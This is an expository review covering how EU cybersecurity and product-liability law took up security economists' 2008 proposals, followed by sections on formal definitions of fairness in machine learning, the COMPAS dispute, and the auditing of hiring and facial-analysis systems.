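Identity theft is only one measure of the notification laws' success. Anderson and colleagues cited a study in which share prices fell significantly after firms disclosed a breach, and they valued the laws as a source of data on incidents. Anderson later added that the laws had helped the insurance market, because writing to 5 million customers costs enough to interest insurers. On the evidence so far, notification provides useful information but is a weak deterrent.

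### Secure products and free patches

Recommendations 5 and 7 concerned the products themselves. Anderson and colleagues compared an insecure PC to a car without a seatbelt, which no dealer could legally sell. They wanted every new PC to come with a current operating system and patching turned on. They cited a study of flaws that Chinese websites exploited in 2007, which found that attacks appeared about two days after a flaw became public, while vendors took nearly two weeks to publish a patch.

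More than half of the exploits in that study appeared only after a patch was available, so releasing patches faster would not have been enough. Some users delayed patching because vendors bundled the fixes with features that could slow a program down or restrict its use. The economists therefore wanted vendors to supply security fixes separately and for free.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in October 2024, follows these proposals closely. Its official text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to sell products with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must provide security updates for free, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. They must also keep these updates separate from new features "where technically feasible", a condition the economists had not included.

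Where automatic updates are suitable, manufacturers must switch them on by default and give users an easy way to opt out. This is gentler on users than the later step the economists thought likely, which was to make people liable for infections if they had turned off automatic patching.

Another clause requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of other people's devices and networks. Anderson complained in 2001 that the owner of a hijacked computer has little reason to protect the website it attacks. The Act puts a duty on the manufacturer instead of trying to change the owner's incentives.

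Enforcement differs more from the 2008 plan. The economists thought it would be enough for vendors to certify their own products, provided they were liable if the certificate was wrong. The Act will let most manufacturers assess their own products, although firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside check. But the main penalty is an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines go to the state, while the economists wanted the people and firms that bore the costs to be able to recover them in court.

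Little of this applies yet. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. The rules on design and patching apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, and they exempt products that reached the market before that date unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A camera sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the Act requiring secure default settings.

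EU simplification has not removed these requirements. The pending Digital Omnibus would change where manufacturers file their reports. A separate omnibus law on AI, already adopted, contains a provision on compliance with the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* describes the provision's purpose as aligning the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. Nobody can yet measure whether the product rules make equipment safer, and the Commission's first evaluation isn't due until December 2030.

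### Liability for defective software

Software companies had long disclaimed liability for defects, as carmakers did for the first sixty years of their industry. Anderson and colleagues thought the problem too large for a single law. They gave the example of a navigation system that sends a driver down a narrow lane, where the vehicle gets stuck. The driver of a private mobile home might have a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, but the owner of a truck carrying seafood that spoils would have none under it, because the directive does not cover business property. Liability could also depend on whether the navigation system was supplied as a device, a program or an online service.

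The EU replaced that directive in October 2024. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they did not yet apply on 5 December. They explicitly define software as a product and also cover digital services built into a product, such as the traffic data a navigation system receives. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. It also can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold, if the defect arose because it failed to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe.

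This meets part of recommendation 6, which asked for vendor liability for unpatched software. The economists had expected such liability to speed up patches, citing a model in which it helps when vendors release patches too rarely. But the new directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for business, so the owner of the seafood still has no claim. A leak of personal data does not by itself create a claim under the directive either. Victims must still rely on their contracts or on national law for many of the losses that security economists study, such as a company's costs after an attack.

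### Damages against internet providers

The fourth recommendation was the most original, and also the most controversial when the economists met with industry and other interested parties. An internet provider can cut off an infected machine, but most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. In a survey that Anderson and colleagues cited, 41% of providers thought they should clean up infected machines, 30% disagreed and the rest were uncertain. The best providers removed fraudulent websites in less than an hour, while others took days or weeks.

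The economists proposed a fixed penalty for any provider that left a machine misbehaving for more than, say, three hours after someone had reported it. With a fixed sum, victims would not have to prove what one infected computer had cost them. The proposal was modelled on the compensation airlines owe passengers who are denied boarding because of overbooking. The provider would pay only the first person, or perhaps the first ten, to report the machine, so that a computer sending millions of spam messages would not lead to millions of claims.

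Such a penalty could also lead providers to disconnect customers because of false reports, which a malicious person could file to knock someone else offline. The economists therefore added a right for users to have their machines reconnected at once if they accepted full liability for what those machines did.

The EU has adopted nothing equivalent. Its 2022 directive on network security requires providers to manage risks to their own systems, but it sets no damages for customers' infected machines. The Digital Services Act, also from 2022, preserves an older rule that generally shields access providers from liability for the traffic they carry. Companies that host websites lose a similar protection if they know of illegal content and fail to act quickly, but that rule dates from 2000. Victims must also still prove their losses under national law, which the fixed penalty was meant to make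 unnecessary.

The lack of penalties for internet providers also weakens recommendation 5. The economists imagined a brand of television so insecure that criminals used it to host fraudulent websites. Providers would pay penalties for keeping the televisions connected, then sue the manufacturer to recover the money. Without penalties, providers have no such costs to recover. The Cyber Resilience Act puts pressure on the manufacturer directly, but it does not make slow providers disconnect machines that criminals have already taken over.

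### How much credit the economists can claim

The breach-notification proposal took about ten years to become a law that applied across the economy. The liability rules will have taken nearly nineteen years, and the rules on secure products nearly twenty. Many other things could have produced the same laws over so long a period.

Anderson wrote in 2012 that the Commission had "eventually adopted" the breach-notification proposal, which by then appeared in the draft GDPR. He had an obvious interest in that reading, and he also wrote that the proposal followed the model of most American states, which may have influenced the Commission themselves. The Commission had also proposed a much narrower notification rule in 2007, before the economists reported. Under that rule, a bank would not have had to tell anyone if criminals fitted one of its cash machines with a device that copied cards. The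 economists may have helped to persuade officials to extend notification to every sector, but Europe would probably have had some breach law without them.

The proposals' influence on the Cyber Resilience Act is harder to trace. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of them through factory-set passwords, and attackers used them to disrupt major websites. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed an available patch. The Commission cited WannaCry when it proposed the Act in 2022. It also argued that products were insecure and that buyers lacked the information to choose better ones, which is close to the economists' diagnosis. Officials may have taken this argument from security economics or reached it themselves after seeing failures like these.

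The clearest case of direct influence is modest. In 2008 the economists recommended that ENISA sponsor research on internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another. ENISA commissioned a wider study of the internet's resilience, written by Anderson, Clayton and others, and published it in 2011. They concluded that it was too early to regulate and that governments should pay for more research.

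Had the fixed penalty become European law, it would have been the best evidence of the economists' influence, because no American state law or existing European plan could easily explain it. The economists also thought it was the measure most likely to make badly run providers improve, and the industry that would have had to pay it objected.

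## Fairness in machine learning: the search for a formal definition

At the start of 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of big data. The reviewers concluded that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and they asked for more technical expertise to stop this. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt responded with a workshop that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In their call, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they put four questions to researchers:

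1. How can a classifier be highly accurate without discriminatory biases, and what are meaningful formal fairness properties?
2. How can one design classifiers that are expressive yet easy to interpret?
3. Can a classifier stay accurate once the public knows which statistical signal it relies on?
4. Are there practical ways to test whether existing classifiers comply with a policy?

Interpretable classifiers became a topic in explainable AI, while public scrutiny and testing fall under manipulation and auditing. The search for a definition of fairness began with the first question, how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will or won't repay. Nobody can remove discriminatory bias from one without deciding what would count as removing it.

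### Four definitions

Hiding each person's race or sex from a classifier does not ensure fairness, because other data often reveal the same information. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives education and income as examples. Researchers therefore looked for fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on a model's predictions or errors across groups of people. In the table, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay a loan, and Ŷ = 1 means that the bank approves it.

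| Criterion | Condition | Meaning for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The probability that Ŷ = 1 is the same in every group | The bank approves the same share of applicants from each group |
| Equalised odds | Given Y, the probability that Ŷ = 1 is the same in every group | People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, and so do people who would default |
| Predictive parity | Given Ŷ = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is the same in every group | The same share of approved borrowers repay in each group |
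| Individual fairness | The treatment of any two people differs by no more than the people do | Applicants with similar creditworthiness have similar chances of a loan |

Demographic parity suits decisions such as hiring, where a law or policy may call for proportional shares. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) identified two flaws in it. A bank could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, so long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if repayment rates differ between groups, the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the people who will repay. The paper instead proposed equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always meets, and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which only requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every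 group.

Predictive parity matters most to the person who acts on the predictions. If "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and 40% for another, a judge has a reason to treat people with that label differently depending on their group. Calibration is the corresponding condition for scores, and requires that people with the same score have the predicted outcome at the same rate in every group.

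Individual fairness predates the workshop. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) assumed a function *d*(*x*, *y*) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier *M* may choose outcomes at random, so *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*. The classifier is fair if the distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) is at most *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of people. Given *d*, a standard optimisation method finds the fair classifier that minimises its user's loss.

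The hard part is finding the measure *d*. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and they admitted that justifying access to it was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. About fifty experts met in 2018 to assess the state of the field. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) observed in their report on the meeting, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, that defining the measure would itself seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem.

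### The dispute over COMPAS

The differences between these criteria became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as higher risk, and its tables give these results:

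| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored as higher risk among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored as low risk among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the unequal errors that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants scored as higher risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of judges using the scores, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

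Both sides' figures were largely right, but they measured fairness by different criteria. Several teams of researchers soon showed that no tool could have satisfied both criteria, because reoffending rates differed between the groups and prediction is imperfect.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's (2017) proof in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* uses four quantities for each group. The base rate (*p*) is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

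In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN*. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are trivial, such as a tool whose flags are never wrong.

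Suppose two groups have 2,000 people each, and a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 700 of them and 175 of the other 1,000, for a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 400 people reoffend. The tool flags 280 of them and 70 of the other 1,600, for a false positive rate of about 4.4%. A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the tool's flags are equally reliable in both.

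The same formula shows that most of the COMPAS gap ProPublica reported was unavoidable under Northpointe's criterion. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, the PPV was 61.4% and the FNR 37.4%. If COMPAS had had these values for both black and white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

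- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend, *y* the average score of people who do, and *p* a group's base rate. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of *p* only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores that come close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions.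 Their result doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies equally to human judges.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. If a classifier flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of non-reoffenders, it will flag a larger share of the group with the higher reoffending rate. The only exception is a classifier that flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which makes it useless as a predictor.

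These proofs do not settle which criterion should be given up. Chouldechova considered a policy under which higher-risk defendants get the longest sentence in a permitted range and everyone else gets the shortest. If those sentences differ by a year, ProPublica's error rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. A court could close this gap by using different cutoffs for the two groups, but it would then be treating defendants with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. People who disagree about COMPAS often disagree about which of these is worse, and more data would not settle that.

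Better data could change the size of the conflict, however. ProPublica's base rates count arrests, and Chouldechova and Roth point out that arrest data, especially for drug crimes, may be skewed towards minorities whom the police watch more closely. Part of the difference in base rates may therefore come from policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

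### The same search in the 1960s and 1970s

Much of this work rediscovered earlier ideas about fairness in testing. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded programmes, people began to ask whether employers' and universities' tests were discriminatory. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) compared the definitions that test researchers proposed over the next decade with those of machine learning.

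In 1966 Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if it consistently overpredicted or underpredicted the performance of members of some group. Her definition is close to calibration. Nancy Cole proposed equal opportunity in 1973, 43 years before Hardt and colleagues did. Robert Linn described predictive parity in the same year as Cole's proposal, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described equalised odds in 1976.

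Richard Darlington had already found the conflict in 1971. He expressed four criteria as rules about how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose that later performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 between group and score. Robert Thorndike's criterion, that each group's share of selected candidates should match its share of successful ones, requires 0.2. A third, which resembles equalised odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and demographic parity requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later.

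The value for Thorndike's rule lies between the other two non-zero values, but Darlington doubted that the rule would persuade people. He wrote that psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise".

In March 1976 the main journal of educational measurement devoted an issue to fair selection. Research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. Several researchers had concluded that each criterion contained a value judgement that statistics could not make. In 2001 Cole wrote that the research had produced no analysis that could "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness", and that the profession's views of fairness often conflicted with the public's.

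One narrower line of work did last. Test designers still check whether people of equal ability but from different groups have the same chance of answering a particular question correctly, and use the results to find questions to examine or remove. Because they usually measure ability by the score on the same test, the check can't reveal a bias that all the questions share. But it gives them something definite to do, unlike the general definitions.

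### Accuracy under one criterion

Researchers who choose a single fairness criterion can then ask how accurate a classifier can be while meeting it. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues gave a method for meeting equalised odds by postprocessing, which leaves the trained model unchanged. In lending, for example, the model gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cutoff. Each cutoff produces a true positive rate (the share of good borrowers who get a loan) and a false positive rate. Moving the cutoff traces a curve of these pairs for each group. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same pair, so the method picks the best pair that all groups can reach, choosing at random between cutoffs if necessary. As a result, groups whose behaviour the model predicts well may have to accept less accurate decisions.

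Many researchers assumed they could improve on a method as simple as postprocessing. Some altered the training data and others the training algorithm, and hundreds of papers reported better results. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identified two faults in the comparisons. Researchers often compared a new method built on one model with postprocessing applied to a weaker model. They also compared methods that only reduced the gap in error rates with postprocessing that removed it, which lowers accuracy more.

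To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained to be fair and chose new cutoffs that ignored fairness and maximised accuracy. This "unprocessing" showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then postprocessed the model with the best scores to every level of inequality in error rates, from its original gap down to zero. On a task of predicting income from US census data, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 38 percentage points across four racial groups.

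They trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where both researchers worked, summarised the finding as showing that the method that works is the simplest one, which "was there first".

So for equal error rates on data of this kind, seven years of more elaborate methods had not improved on the 2016 baseline's trade-off. Hardt had an interest in this result because he helped invent the baseline, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results for others to check. The result was also consistent with an earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues that postprocessing a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal result.

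The elaborate methods did produce the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks, possibly because they use more computing power in training. But they did not provide a better way to turn good predictions into equal error rates.

Cruz and Hardt tested only five fairness methods, because few others had usable code. They used only tabular data, so their results may not hold for images and text. They left out COMPAS because of problems with its data. They also took equal error rates as the goal without asking whether that was the right goal.

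Postprocessing also raises a legal problem because it applies different cutoffs to different groups. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking test-takers only against others of their own ethnic group, which had a similar effect. Congress banned this practice in 1991. Postprocessing, the most effective known method, may therefore be unlawful in American hiring, where many people would want to use it.

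### What replaced the single definition

Test fairness research faded after its researchers failed to agree, but machine-learning fairness has kept growing. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato et al., 2026) cites AI Index figures showing that the number of papers on fairness and bias at major AI conferences doubled from 2023 to 2024. The disagreement over definitions has become teaching material. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) presents the main definitions as mutually inconsistent and describes a company that tells a judge it has "mathematically proven" its algorithm fair when it has met only one of them.

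Researchers now tend to choose a fairness criterion for each use instead of looking for one definition. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) describes researchers moving from one metric to the next in search of one that fits each situation. Choosing case by case is reasonable, but it lets a developer pick whichever metric the system already passes.

Some researchers have kept the statistical criteria but applied them to many more groups, because a classifier can treat women and black people fairly on average and still treat black women badly. Chouldechova and Roth saw promise in methods that enforce a criterion across a huge number of overlapping subgroups at once. But small subgroups provide little data. In a group of 20 applicants, a single decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic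 Fairness*, found that standard metrics often flag noise in small groups as violations, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. He proposes statistical tests that account for group size and identify groups too small for any conclusion.

Other work has looked beyond the classifier. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) listed choices that the usual criteria take for granted, including the options open to the decision-maker. If a court can only detain or release people, a criterion can be used to check whether detention is distributed equally, but not whether the court should have offered text-message reminders or transport to hearings instead. Lindermayr and colleagues want to measure whether the people affected consider a system fair, since those people may reject a system that meets every formal requirement. Their project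 is at an early stage and has no results yet, but Cole had earlier described a similar gap between experts and the public.

The original definitions of fairness are hard to apply to language models, and one 2024 paper is titled *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. Equalised odds and predictive parity require a decision, a true outcome and a list of groups. All of these exist when a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. When the same model drafts a reference letter or gives career advice, there is often no single correct outcome, and nobody may have recorded the user's group. Researchers can still look for stereotypes. Chouldechova and Roth describe an early example, a system trained on news articles to represent words as numbers, which placed "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman". But a general-purpose model that lacks one stereotype may still be unfair. Thorndike argued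 in 1971 that fairness depends on how people use a test's scores, and his point applies even more strongly to a model with thousands of uses.

Barocas and Hardt asked for meaningful "properties", in the plural, so the proofs that these properties conflict do not rule out an answer. As of December 2026, the verdict is "solved in a narrower form". Researchers have defined several properties that correspond to complaints people make. For one of them, equal error rates, they also have a simple method that no tested rival has beaten on tabular data. The narrower answer does not cover the choice between the properties or any bias in the outcomes that a classifier learns to predict. The more ambitious goal of meeting all the main criteria at once was "shown impossible", except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates.

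## Auditing and accountability: what the fairness field changed in practice

In their 2014 NeurIPS workshop call, Barocas and Hardt also asked whether a classifier stays accurate once its signals are public, and whether compliance with a policy can be tested in practice. Theorists have since worked out much of what happens when people know a classifier's rule. Testing for compliance became its own line of research, known as auditing, and New York City made one form of it compulsory for employers.

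### When people know the rule

A bank that explains how it scores applicants also tells them what to change. In 2015 Hardt and three colleagues modelled this as a two-move game they called strategic classification. The bank announces its rule, and then each applicant decides whether changing their data is worth it.

Suppose a bank has one loan applicant at each whole score from 0 to 100, and only those who start at 60 or more will repay. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs the applicant $10 and doesn't improve their ability to repay, so nobody will spend money to gain more than 20 points. If the bank announces a cutoff of 60, applicants from 40 to 59 raise their scores to 60, and the bank makes 20 bad loans. If it announces a cutoff of 80, applicants from 60 to 79 raise their scores to 80 and those below 60 don't try, so the bank lends to everyone who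 will repay and nobody who won't.

Borrowers pay for this accuracy. The 20 good borrowers with scores between 60 and 79 spend $2,100 in total to prove they will repay, which their original scores already showed. If members of a poorer group had to pay $20 a point, they could raise their scores by only 10 points, and the bank would refuse those with true scores from 60 to 69 even though they would repay.

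Hardt and colleagues proved that a nearly optimal rule is easy to compute when the bank knows people's costs of changing their data and those costs have a suitably simple form. For arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

Banks rarely know these costs. They are more likely to retrain their models on recent data, and applicants then respond to the new model. Juan Perdomo, Hardt and two others studied this loop in 2020 under the name performative prediction, or prediction that changes the data it is about. In the example, a bank that starts with a cutoff of 60 finds that 20 of the 21 applicants exactly at the cutoff default, so it raises the cutoff to 61. The applicants adjust, and the bank raises it again. The bank stops at 70, where 10 of the 21 applicants at the cutoff default and 11 repay, because raising it further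 would appear to lose more good loans than bad ones. The cutoff now fits the data it produces, but the bank still makes 10 bad loans, while it would make none with a cutoff of 80.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if the training objective is mathematically well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and people's data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable point is close to the best possible point. The bank in the example counts right and wrong decisions, and that objective is not well behaved in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it.

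As of December 2026, the verdict on the question about public signals is "solved in a narrower form". A designer who knows how much money or effort it takes people to change their data can often keep a classifier accurate. This answer doesn't address who bears the burden of that accuracy, and it usually assumes that the designer can tell gaming from improvement. An applicant who raises a score by paying off debts may have become a better borrower, but data from before the rule was public may not show whether that happened.

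### Gender Shades and the second test

An audit is a test of a working system against a stated standard, by its owner or by an outsider. The best-known outside audit in the field tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that two standard collections of test images consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). A product could therefore score well on such a collection while performing badly on darker-skinned people. They built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

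None of the three products had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, their error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, according to MIT News. For the women with the darkest skin, two of the products had error rates above 46%, little better than random guessing.

The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from information security, where researchers often warn a vendor before they publish a flaw. They sent the companies the paper in December 2017, with the names removed, and published the named results in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the test again and added two companies. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled worst and best.

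| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in 2018 released new versions within about seven months, and their products also became more accurate overall. This is good evidence that public naming works, but not proof. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement can't be compared with that of the named companies. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when announcing their updates, which few companies do for changes they would have made anyway.

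In the second test, outside auditors measured an error rate of 16.97% for IBM's system on darker-skinned women, while IBM reported 3.46% on its own version of the test. IBM had counted only the cases in which its system was at least 99% confident. An audit standard therefore has to specify which cases count, because otherwise the company can choose them.

*Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies' products on a new set of images. On gender classification, the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had already been publicly audited, and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which had not. Microsoft and Amazon had smaller gaps on gender classification than on the other tasks, and the study suggests that companies may fix only what auditors have publicly tested. A separate US government evaluation in 2019 covered 189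 programs from most of the industry. On the more consequential task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. Civil rights groups and members of Congress had cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns. But the companies acted during nationwide protests over racial equality, which may have mattered more than the research.

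### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The company being audited chooses its own auditor, as in the security evaluations that Ross Anderson criticised.

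The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio measures demographic parity and does not account for who would have done the job well. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires no action when an audit finds a disparity.

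Many tools score candidates instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this can miss serious bias. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company with a commercial interest in auditing, but simple arithmetic is enough to check their point. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only 20 people, no woman gets an interview.

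For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only certain uses of software and gives employers wide discretion to decide whether theirs is one of them. An employer whose audit turns out badly has a reason to decide that its use is not covered, since a published disparity could help rejected applicants sue. The published audits may therefore show less disparity than the unpublished ones.

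Even a published audit may not help the people it is meant for. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on its study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. In December 2025 the state comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

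Testing for compliance has been "solved in a narrower form". Auditors can test a product against a numerical standard if anyone can buy it and its task has known right answers. When a system runs inside a company, they still need the owner's cooperation. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty to publish is weak if the company decides whether the duty applies.

### The conference and its own assessment

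The first workshop was one crowded day in Montreal, according to a participant's account, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Its successor, a full conference called FAT\*, opened in New York in February 2018 with 17 papers and more than 450 people. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT after its 2020 meeting. Its 2019 call for papers included a separate track for auditing.

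FAccT published 70 papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). It remains small beside the main machine-learning conferences; NeurIPS published 5,286 papers in 2025. Submissions to FAccT rose from 725 in 2024 to 812 in 2025 (FAccT, 2025) and 985 in 2026 (FAccT, 2026). The 2026 conference accepted 325 papers, about 50% more than in 2025. Part of that increase came from a new procedure that let researchers revise and resubmit their papers. At the 2025 acceptance rate, the conference would have accepted about 264.

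*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified all 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness, against 26% each for transparency and accountability. Most of the fairness papers looked at unequal outcomes between groups, and few looked at whether the procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed technical tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation or enforcement. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, more than a sixth used COMPAS, the criminal-risk data at the centre of the 2016 dispute.

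They also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents generally thought the research had had less practical impact than people had expected. They rated work on algorithms highly for intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society, and thought the field had achieved most in criminal justice and hiring. They were more positive about how much the conference had exposed them to other disciplines, rating this 3.95 out of 5 on average. Only 60 people (6.5%) replied, and those with strong complaints may have been more likely to do so. None described themselves as conservative. The evidence that regulation was neglected is stronger than the evidence about impact, because it comes from the classification of papers rather than the survey.

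Later reviews point to some change. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) classified 1,570 papers in computer science and law by their titles and abstracts. The share that dealt with a specific domain, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, still a minority. The research overwhelmingly concerned North America and Europe. An earlier analysis, cited in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), found that 84% of FAccT studies looked only at Western populations.

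Transfer to industry also remains limited. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, which reviewed 95 studies up to September 2025, rated the proposed solutions low to medium in readiness for industrial use and found little collaboration with companies. There is also no sign of a shift towards governance at the conference. Laufer and Jain's team classed 9.9% of the early papers as law, and in 2026 law and policy was the main area of 30 of the 325 accepted papers, or 9.2%, though the categories differ.

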